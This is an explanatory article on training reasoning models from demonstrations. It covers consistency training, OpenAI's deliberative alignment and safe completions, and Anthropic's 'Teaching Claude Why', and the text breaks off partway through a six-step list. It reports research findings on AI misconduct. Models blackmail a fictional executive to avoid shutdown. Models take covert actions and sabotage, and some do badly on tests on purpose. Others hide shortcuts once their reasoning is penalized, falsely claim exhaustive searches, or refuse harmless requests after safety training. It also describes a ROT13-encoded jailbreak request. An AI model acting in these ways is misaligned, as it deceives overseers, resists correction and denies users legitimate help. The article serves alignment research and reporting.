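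When a model writes its answer, it attends most to the beginning of the trace, which sets out the problem, and to the end, which settles the result. The middle of a long trace often repeats checks and tries approaches that fail, so a trace that loses only a fifth of its tokens still contains plenty of searching and checking. This finding therefore doesn't contradict Li, Cao and colleagues, whose student got worse when they deleted every thinking step. A four-step refund trace has no repeated checks or failed attempts to remove, and cutting its middle would remove the check for exceptions.

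Masking gave a similar result in other kinds of training. Hwang and colleagues kept the middle fifth of each trace in the context but excluded it from the training update. In on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores the student's own attempts, this raised the average from 61.2% to as much as 63.4%.

### Mixed step sizes and mixed teachers

The same researchers tried other ways of shortening the 1,000 traces, which gives some evidence about step size. When they kept a random selection of steps, the largest model averaged 70.9%, compared with 73.5% for whole traces. When Claude Sonnet 4 condensed the traces, the average fell to 60.1%. The researchers think condensing disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning. An earlier method that mixes long and condensed traces scored 71.9%. The gap between that and 73.5% is small enough that it may be chance, but mixing step sizes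 brought no benefit.

There is less evidence on mixing teachers. Joshi, Magen and colleagues proved that two experts can be harder to learn from than one, but their proof concerns simple artificial learners. LIMO's carefully graded traces worked very well despite coming from several sources.

Training on a weak teacher's responses can do more damage than training on a mixture. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Gemini's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When it was trained on its own responses to the same questions instead, it scored 89.1%. In another experiment, training it on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is one generation older, gave an MMLU score only half a point lower than training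 it on its own responses.

### Instructions that the trace ignores

Stating the required format in the prompt is often not enough. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one simple rule for the reasoning, such as to reason in French, use no commas or stay under a word limit. They found that the models seldom obeyed these rules while reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, but it exceeded the limit with its opening remark that the user wanted a short response.

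On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of traces. When the same rules applied to reasoning in the main response, they followed them in 57.3% of cases. None ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON, a standard data format. They were also less likely to comply on harder questions. Pointing out the failure and letting the model try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%.

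Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, one of the six models, on its own traces after rewriting them to follow the rules. About 95% of the rewritten traces followed the rules.

| Training of GPT-OSS-20B | Traces that obey the rule | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 rewritten examples | 27% | 73% |
| 715 more | 44% | 68% |

Demonstrations quadrupled compliance, but it was still far lower than in the examples, and accuracy dropped by nine points. The researchers blame overfitting, since the training questions were quite different from the test questions.

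These rules concern layout, and a model may follow a procedure's substance better than its format. In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, models followed nearly every rule when the prompt included a verified route. But the study scored the models' actions, not how they wrote their reasoning.

### Training on the answer to a neutral question

Even if a model learns from uniform examples, customers will phrase things in their own way, and some will push for a particular answer. A sycophantic model, which tends to agree with a user's stated view, often writes a plausible reasoning trace supporting that view without mentioning that the user suggested it.

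Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, devised a way to reduce this without writing any demonstrations:

1. The model answers a neutral question x and writes a response y, including its reasoning.
2. The developer adds a misleading nudge to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", which gives x′.
3. The model trains to give its original response to the altered question, by minimising −log p(y | x′).

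This is the reverse of instruction removal, because the developer adds text to the prompt after generating the response instead of deleting text from it. The nudge points to a random option, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on just one kind of nudge, a user suggesting an answer, then tested it with nine kinds on new tasks. Most rows below show how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when nudged towards it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of two options show how often it changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own responses to neutral questions.

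| Nudge | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options change places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
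| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training reduced the effect of the nudge used in training by 86% and the effect of the others by 37% on average. The control shows that part of this reduction came from further training of any kind. The researchers had worded the training nudge in 64 slightly different ways, and with a single wording the effect of the other kinds fell by only 20%. The method failed when the two options swapped places, perhaps because the swap adds no text to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore.

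The training also did not make the model's answers more consistent when a question was reworded. Chua and colleagues wrote ten versions of each question and measured how much the answers varied in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time and 1 corresponds to an even split between two answers. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, so resisting pressure and answering consistently across rewordings are evidently separate skills.

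Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to newer models. Training raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%. On one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, the success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test, it answered 73.1% of them, down from 98.1%. Every jailbreak example in the training set had ended in a refusal, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with proper answers would fix this.

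Matching the network's internal activity on the two prompts reduced sycophancy about as well as matching its words, and it caused fewer needless refusals. However, 52.2% of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

### When the neutral answer is wrong

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well when the prompt doesn't nudge it toward an answer. Suppose the model overlooks the exception for faulty goods and refuses the kettle refund. A second customer writes the same letter but adds, "I believe faulty items are covered for a year", and the model grants the refund. Consistency training would use the refusal as the target for both letters, so the model would learn to ignore the second customer's remark and refuse both refunds.

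The method can therefore make a model repeat a mistake more consistently. Chua and colleagues' training made GPT-3.5 Turbo better at resisting pressure, but the model answered 61.5% of neutral questions correctly afterwards, compared with 62.9% before. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model can become consistently unsafe, and for their jailbreak training they kept only examples where it had refused the plain request. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as showing that the training can worsen bad behaviour that a model already has. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concerns a different problem, that a model can learn to disregard hints without learning which ones deserve attention.

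The training can also hide a nudge's influence. A response to a neutral question never mentions a nudge, so a model trained to copy it learns not to mention one either. Imran and colleagues found that when a nudge still changed the answer, two models' reasoning traces mentioned its influence much less often after training.

Their alternative leaves the wording of the trace alone. The model makes many attempts at both versions of a question, and reinforcement learning pushes the two rates of giving the suggested answer together. An attempt at the nudged question gets the reward

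−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where p is the rate with the nudge, p₀ is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this attempt gave the suggested answer and 0 if it did not. If the rates are 40% and 5%, an attempt that follows the nudge gets −0.21 and one that resists gets +0.14. On kinds of nudge not used in training, this worked as well as ordinary consistency training or better, and the models mostly kept mentioning the nudge. It needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000, but 256 attempts at each.

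### A checklist for writing examples

- Use one format for every trace, and check what the software inserts when a trace is missing. For Llama-R1-8B, this detail decided whether 71% of chemistry traces survived or almost none.
- Keep the steps about the same size. Condensed traces did much worse than full ones, and mixing the two brought no benefit, although this evidence comes from one model.
- Show the exceptions along with the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from examples of refusing disguised requests and then refused harmless ones too.
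- Give every trace its beginning and its end. If a long trace must be shorter, remove repetition from the middle, and don't let the length limit cut off the conclusion.
- After training, count the missing and unfinished traces, including in subjects that the examples did not cover. Chemistry scores rose while the reasoning disappeared, and much of the harm showed up only in mathematics.
- Test the model on reworded questions as well as misleading ones. Chua and colleagues' model got much better at resisting nudges but no better at giving the same answer to a paraphrase.

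## OpenAI's deliberative alignment: reasoning from a written policy

A model trained on examples of refusals has to infer the policy behind them, and may refuse harmless requests too, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the policy itself. The company trained its o-series reasoning models, including o1, to recall the relevant part of a written safety policy and reason about it before answering.

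OpenAI thought earlier models failed partly because they had to answer immediately, without working through borderline cases. They also had to infer the rules from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries unclear. Some earlier methods did start from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges responses against a list of principles. But OpenAI points out that training then uses only the resulting labels, so the model never learns the text of the principles.

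### How the policy gets into the examples

OpenAI sorts safety-related requests into categories, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and writes a policy for each. Training then has six steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, a program adds the policy for its category to the prompt. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
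3. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the examples, and the program discards the poor ones.
4. The program deletes the policy from the prompts, which makes this a case of instruction removal.
5. The model trains by supervised fine-tuning on the requests, traces and answers.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests without seeing the policy. A judge that has the policy scores the answers.

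Write c for the policy that applies to request x, and p₀ for the helpful model from the first step. That model draws a trace z and an answer y from p₀(z, y | x, c). If J is the judge's score and τ is the pass mark, fine-tuning minimises

−log p(z, y | x), over examples with J(x, z, y, c) ≥ τ,

and reinforcement learning maximises

E[J(x, y, c)], where the model draws z and y from p(z, y | x).

The judge always has the policy, while the model in training never does. The judge scores the trace z only when it selects demonstrations.

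Nobody has to write the reasoning traces or answers by hand. A shop with a written refund policy and a file of customers' letters could make process demonstrations with this method, even if its clerks had never recorded their reasoning.

A reference to the deleted instructions would have been a flaw in Orca 2's traces, but deliberative alignment includes such references on purpose. Its traces repeat parts of the policy, so by learning to predict the traces, the model memorises the rules and learns how to apply them.

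### A request in code

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user asks how to handle payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't trace him. He tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message.

In the trace, the model first decodes the request letter by letter. It then applies the policy, reasoning that running such a site might be legal, but that helping the user avoid the police would count as facilitating wrongdoing. It returns to the instruction to answer in plain text and concludes that the code is probably a trick to get around the policy. It answers with a one-sentence refusal.

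A demonstration with only the answer would show scrambled letters followed by a refusal. A model could learn to refuse any encoded request, or any request about pornography. The trace rules out both lessons because in it the model decodes the message without objecting to the code and notes that the site itself may be legal. Zhou and colleagues spelled out the carry rule in long addition for the same reason.

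*On Deliberative Alignment*, an early commentary, finds the reasoning rather slow-witted but agrees that it reaches the right answer for the right reason. OpenAI chose and shortened this example, so it illustrates what the method is meant to produce but doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

### Jailbreaks and needless refusals

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests. StrongREJECT combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and OpenAI's measure counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on StrongREJECT and fail XSTest, so the two results need to be read together.

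On the two tests, o1 resisted more jailbreaks and allowed more harmless requests than the other models. Safety training often improves one of these at the expense of the other. OpenAI reports that the training carried over well to out-of-distribution safety cases. *On Deliberative Alignment* points out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that did not reason about a policy first, so new ones aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

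This comparison cannot show how much the demonstrations helped, because o1 differs from the other models in much more than its safety training. In the full paper, Guan and colleagues tested this more closely by training four versions of a model, with safety data in the imitation stage, the reinforcement stage, both or neither. The version with safety data in both stages did best at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, the version with none did worst, and the other two fell in between. The demonstrations therefore improved these results beyond what the judge's scores achieved alone.

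### What the demonstrations contribute

Later experiments with open models suggest that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on. Suppose a model responds safely to a certain request 5% of the time. A group of eight attempts will then contain no safe response about 66% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. If demonstrations raise the safe share to 50%, this happens in fewer than one group in 200.

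*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found an effect of this kind in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers added safe reference answers to reinforcement learning, the share of safe attempts at harmful requests rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, and the average error rate on safety tests fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning without an imitation stage left a safety gap of more than 10% at three model sizes, despite a carefully designed reward.

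Demonstrations can also help keep a model from applying a policy too broadly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a model trained with reinforcement learning without first being trained on safety demonstrations was still safe, but it refused more harmless requests.

The demonstrations may not need to be very good. For *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), researchers collected four of DeepSeek-R1's responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts and removed those with empty traces, leaving about 3,600 examples. The traces had to contain useful ways of reasoning for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but the responses did not all have to be perfectly safe. The researchers also stopped the imitation stage early, because a lightly trained model writes more varied attempts, and found this crucial to the reinforcement learning that followed.

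Researchers disagree about how much imitation alone can achieve. STAR-1, an open dataset modelled on deliberative alignment, has only 1,000 examples with traces that reason from safety policies. Fine-tuning on it, without a reinforcement stage, improved the safety of open reasoning models by an average of 40% across four tests and lowered their scores on five reasoning tasks by an average of 1.1%. *Beyond SFT* (2025), however, found that fine-tuning on long safety traces improved safety inconsistently, weakened reasoning and worked poorly across different families of models. Because results for individual models can differ from an average like STAR-1's, developers should test the particular model they are training.

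The strongest evidence for imitation comes from much larger models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, researchers applied only Google's supervised fine-tuning to pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the finished models, which had also undergone reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected a different result, and they warn against applying this one to other model families. The result shows that Google's reinforcement learning changed these safety properties little, but reinforcement learning aimed more directly at safety, like OpenAI's, might change them more.

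### Safe completions in GPT-5

OpenAI kept the two stages for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but changed what they teach. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that o1 and o3 had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a request for technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance when it read like an engineering specification, but refused when the same question was worded more bluntly.

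The newer method evaluates the response instead. In the imitation stage, the demonstrations show the model choosing a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. When asked the engineering version of the question, GPT-5 declined to give figures but pointed to the relevant safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

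In the reinforcement stage, one reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product,

r = h × s.

With invented scores, four responses to a risky request might compare like this:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
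| Overview without that detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward, even if it is helpful. A flat refusal also gets little reward, but a response can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by offering a safer alternative.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether the response would make serious harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. GPT-5 may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse even general information to a user who says he wants to blow up a building.

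To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model similar to o4-mini, varying only the safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each prompt, and had another model grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where its average helpfulness score was more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

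That last gain is less impressive because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so a model trained to add advice or alternatives will almost automatically score higher. The improvement on ambiguous requests is better evidence, but the experiment changed the demonstrations and the rewards together, so their effects can't be separated. Yuan and colleagues describe the reinforcement stage as the main change.

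### When the written policy is not enough

A model can follow a policy well and still do harm if the policy is bad or incomplete. *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that the method suits an AI that has the right aims but makes mistakes within a fixed set of rules. If its aims are wrong, reasoning more carefully about the rules only helps it do the wrong thing. The commentary also warns that using a model to judge attempts during training could entrench early mistakes. OpenAI checks the results against human judgements afterwards, but people would catch only the problems they can recognise.

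Readers of the commentary also objected that a rule against doing X gives no practical guidance on actions with a small chance of causing X, or on situations where every option breaks some rule. One reader described machines whose operators must sometimes exceed the stated limits to prevent a disaster. The operators know from colleagues how much margin the engineers left, but no manual mentions it.

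*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tries to solve part of this problem by adding cases to the rules, so that the model can reason from examples of how a rule applies. The refund desk's policy, for instance, might include the case of the leaking kettle along with the exception for faulty goods.

Someone also has to decide what the policy should be. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes this as the more important question as AI systems take on more responsibility. It compares documents that would give the final say to the company, the government, the written rules or ordinary people, and finds risks in all of them.

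### Training a model not to act covertly

*On Deliberative Alignment* noted that the method could prevent deception only as far as the policy forbade it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an experiment with OpenAI that used a new policy. It told models not to deceive people or act covertly, and explained what to do when this conflicted with another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

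The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini in a narrow set of situations that gave the models a reason to break rules secretly. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training, covering behaviour such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. Some were set in companies or software projects, and others in strategic games.

| Share of runs | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13.0% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
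| Trace mentions being evaluated | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer in both models. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that the researchers started with the versions OpenAI was already selling. Those versions had already been through a lot of safety training, which for o3 included deliberative alignment, but o3 had still acted covertly in 13% of runs. Learning to reason about one policy evidently had not been enough to prevent behaviour that a different policy covers.

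The second row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. In separate tests with o3, Apollo Research showed that reasoning about being evaluated makes covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising that they are being tested, and that part might not carry over to real use.

The figures put a rough limit on how much of the improvement this could explain. If every trained o3 run that mentioned an evaluation would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, it would account for 5.5 of 8.4 points, a much larger share. But this calculation leaves out runs in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how common those were.

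Training that doesn't target covert actions can also make models mention evaluations. During separate reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve a model's abilities, the share of runs in which the model mentioned evaluations rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

The researchers also read traces from the remaining failures. In some, the model acted covertly without mentioning the policy, while in others it reasoned about the policy and then broke it. Very rarely, it invented a principle or badly misrepresented a real one. One disadvantage of deleting the policy from the prompt is that a model working from memory can misquote its rules.

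Apollo Research then tested whether the training could override a bad goal the model already had. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor called "GPT-5", which also made it much more likely to act covertly in unrelated situations. Training on the policy largely suppressed the goal, but the researchers could still find cases where the model pursued it when they searched harder. If they had also taught the model to resist the training, the goal might have been harder to suppress.

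Later training can also weaken the effect. After more training in skills such as programming, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions than rules in its reasoning traces. Apollo Research concluded that the method, as tested, would not be enough for future models.

### Why the judge does not see the reasoning

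In the reinforcement stage, OpenAI's judge sees the model's answer but not its reasoning trace. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains why with a story about a history teacher who had students write a reflection on how they did their homework, and graded it. The students all wrote about seeking out original sources, though they had all used Wikipedia. If the judge scored the trace, a model could likewise earn a better score by changing what it wrote about its decision without changing the decision.

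Halstead and Westover studied cases in which an o-series model falsely claimed to have made an exhaustive search, and suggest that deliberative alignment may help explain them. A judge that sees only the answer, and not the reasoning trace, cannot check such a claim, so it may reward a false one.

A score did reach the trace in a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The run accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the traces, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

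*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty would then have quadrupled the number of unmentioned shortcuts without reducing the total.

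In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026 but found little damage. Using a new detection system, it discovered that some of the models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to read the traces. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the trace made no measurable difference to the graders' scores. A general measure of how much people could learn from the model's traces also stayed about the same. For the related GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no effect on that measure.

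*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with this analysis. The reviewer says the analysis removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had, but he still sees a possible rare but important effect. If one in a thousand of the graded attempts mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked down only those, they would make up 15 in a million of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would show it. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

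OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately scored reasoning traces. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected attempts than any released model did. The properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer accepts this result for those properties but expects that others could change faster.

The two companies' results are compatible. Google's penalty acted directly on the reasoning, while OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but apparently gave it little weight. The effect probably depends on how much the reasoning changes the score, not simply on whether the grader can read it. Anthropic has had the same problem on a larger scale, with reasoning exposed in 8% of the reinforcement-learning attempts for three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

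Hiding the reasoning trace from the judge only partly shields it from training pressure. The same network produces the trace and the answer, so training on answers can also change how the model reasons. Redwood Research thinks this spillover could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental trace grading at OpenAI.

Some developers deliberately reward the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) includes a reward for identifying the safety problem in the trace, and removing this reward made the model substantially less safe against both plainly malicious requests and disguised ones. The experiment measured how safe the model was, not whether its traces still reported everything relevant to its decisions, so it does not contradict Google's finding. Rewarding the reasoning could make a model safer while making its traces less complete.

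### Choosing demonstrations also shapes the trace

Deliberative alignment scores reasoning at only one stage, when the judge selects the demonstrations. Suppose 100 candidate traces contain a shortcut and 80 of them admit it. If the judge rejects half of the traces that admit the shortcut and none of the others, 40 that admit it and 20 that don't will remain. The student then learns from 60 traces with shortcuts instead of 100, but the share that don't admit the shortcut has risen from 20% to 33%.

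This filtering happens once, on a fixed set of examples, while reinforcement learning repeatedly scores what the model writes as it learns. Filtering therefore probably changes the traces less, but it can push them in the same direction. A comment on Redwood Research's review suggests that fine-tuning on traces from any source might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

Companies that publish their training recipes routinely select traces this way. DeepSeek filtered R1's first demonstrations for readability. In a later round, it discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Qwen3's developers removed traces that showed guesswork, were incomprehensible or were inconsistent with the final answer.

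Some of these companies also score traces during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language in its reasoning, and its reward model for harmful content evaluated the trace as well as the answer. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained its M1 model's reasoning with a reward model that turned out to favour length. M1 learned to write longer traces to raise its score, so the developers had to keep correcting the reward model during training.

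None of these recipes includes a test of whether filtering made the model less likely to mention something relevant. Ye and colleagues found when grading traces for LIMO that filters can change how a trace looks and how useful it is. A filter for tidy reasoning could also remove the guesses and contradictions that would have shown a reader that an answer was doubtful.

Filters are much less reliable at removing a tendency from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that discarding demonstrations with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly. The paper examines three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and other models lack: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test. It discusses seven possible reasons filtering fails.

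## Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why": demonstrating reasons as well as actions

Google DeepMind had trouble filtering out a tendency towards blackmail that Gemini showed in an artificial test. Anthropic found the same tendency in its Claude models in 2025, and in May 2026 it described how it had trained newer versions to behave better. Its best training demonstrations showed the assistant giving reasons for its actions.

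### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes the test, which puts a model called Alex in charge of a company's email, with the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has a more global outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 tried in 79 of 100. Models from other developers also tried blackmail, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so as often as Opus 4.

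The researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they designed the scenario to rule out the alternatives. In the emails, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive can't be reached, and the people who might replace Kyle agree with him. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved well. Anthropic knew of no model blackmailing anyone outside experiments, so the rates show how models acted when other options were ruled out and don't measure how often they blackmail people in ordinary use.

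In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote a typical response in which the model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then blackmails anyway, because a shutdown would end its work for American interests. They considered three explanations. Claude's training in being helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have carried over from training in other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

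"Teaching Claude Why" favours the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas Alex acts by itself. In a related sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, as if some of its safety training applied only to a character called Claude.

### Correct conduct, with and without reasons

The team first tried training on situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of "honeypots", scenarios that give the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A model responded to each one, and a judge model discarded every response in which the model took the unethical option. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. They measured the effect by averaging the share of runs with harmful conduct across three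 tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

This misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although all 10,000 transcripts showed correct conduct in very similar situations. Selecting transcripts by the score of a preference model, a reward model trained on judgements of which reply is better, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues think their preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising proper behaviour in this setting.

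They next used instruction removal to change how the model wrote the responses. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to humans. The judge again discarded responses in which the assistant misbehaved, so both sets of transcripts showed correct behavior. This time the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

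Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a competing system. It mostly discusses vessel safety and the coming contest between the two systems, then writes "I will not engage in sabotage" and adds half a sentence about its integrity and unpredictable risks.

In the other, written with the instruction, an assistant could improve its standing by altering performance data. It lists its obligations, notes that altering the data "would constitute falsification of records", and says that the measure used to judge it is unfair. It decides to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through proper channels.

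Both assistants give a reason, so the two kinds of transcript differ in how much reasoning they contain. The second assistant also writes "I am explicitly opposed to deception", which echoes the deleted instruction. Training on that sentence may have helped, since the model learns a description of its own character along with how to behave.

The table includes two further datasets, a larger set of honeypots and a set of conversations in which the assistant gives advice.

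| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method, more honeypots | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers repeated some of the honeypot measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the gap between 15% and 3%.

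### When the user has the dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test can make the test useless for detecting misalignment, because the misalignment rate can fall even if the model hasn't improved elsewhere. In this case it apparently hadn't, since training on correct conduct in honeypots did not improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore wanted training data that looked nothing like the test. In their "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and the assistant advises them without reading any emails or taking any actions.

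In one conversation, which the researchers picked at random, the user is responsible for the cybersecurity of a regional power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that might affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. Attackers now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and the user wants to know whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

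The assistant declines to name a number, saying that it doesn't know the grid well enough and that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should share in the decision. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of the 2019 failure. It suggests automating only low-impact, easily reversed measures and looking for ways to speed up approval of the rest.

Three million tokens of these advice conversations lowered the misalignment rate about as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots with reasoning, even though the conversations have little to do with blackmail. The model trained on advice also did best in the overall misaligned behaviour category of an older version of the broader assessment. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more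 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

The training also changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail test. In a published example, it considers five options, including blackmail, exposing the affair to company leaders and raising legitimate concerns about the schedule. It rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, notes that the chief executive approved the shutdown, and complies. Although the advice data had only shown the model weighing other people's options, the model weighed its own in much the same way.

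### Six steps to a piece of advice

The advice data follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. Claude Sonnet 4 did the writing, because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misalignment. The process has six steps:

1. Claude breaks the constitution into smaller sections.
2. It invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
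3. It drafts the user's message and the system prompt, the background instructions for the assistant.
4. It reviews and rewrites these prompts, for example because real users seldom introduce themselves by name or explain the whole context.
5. It writes a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
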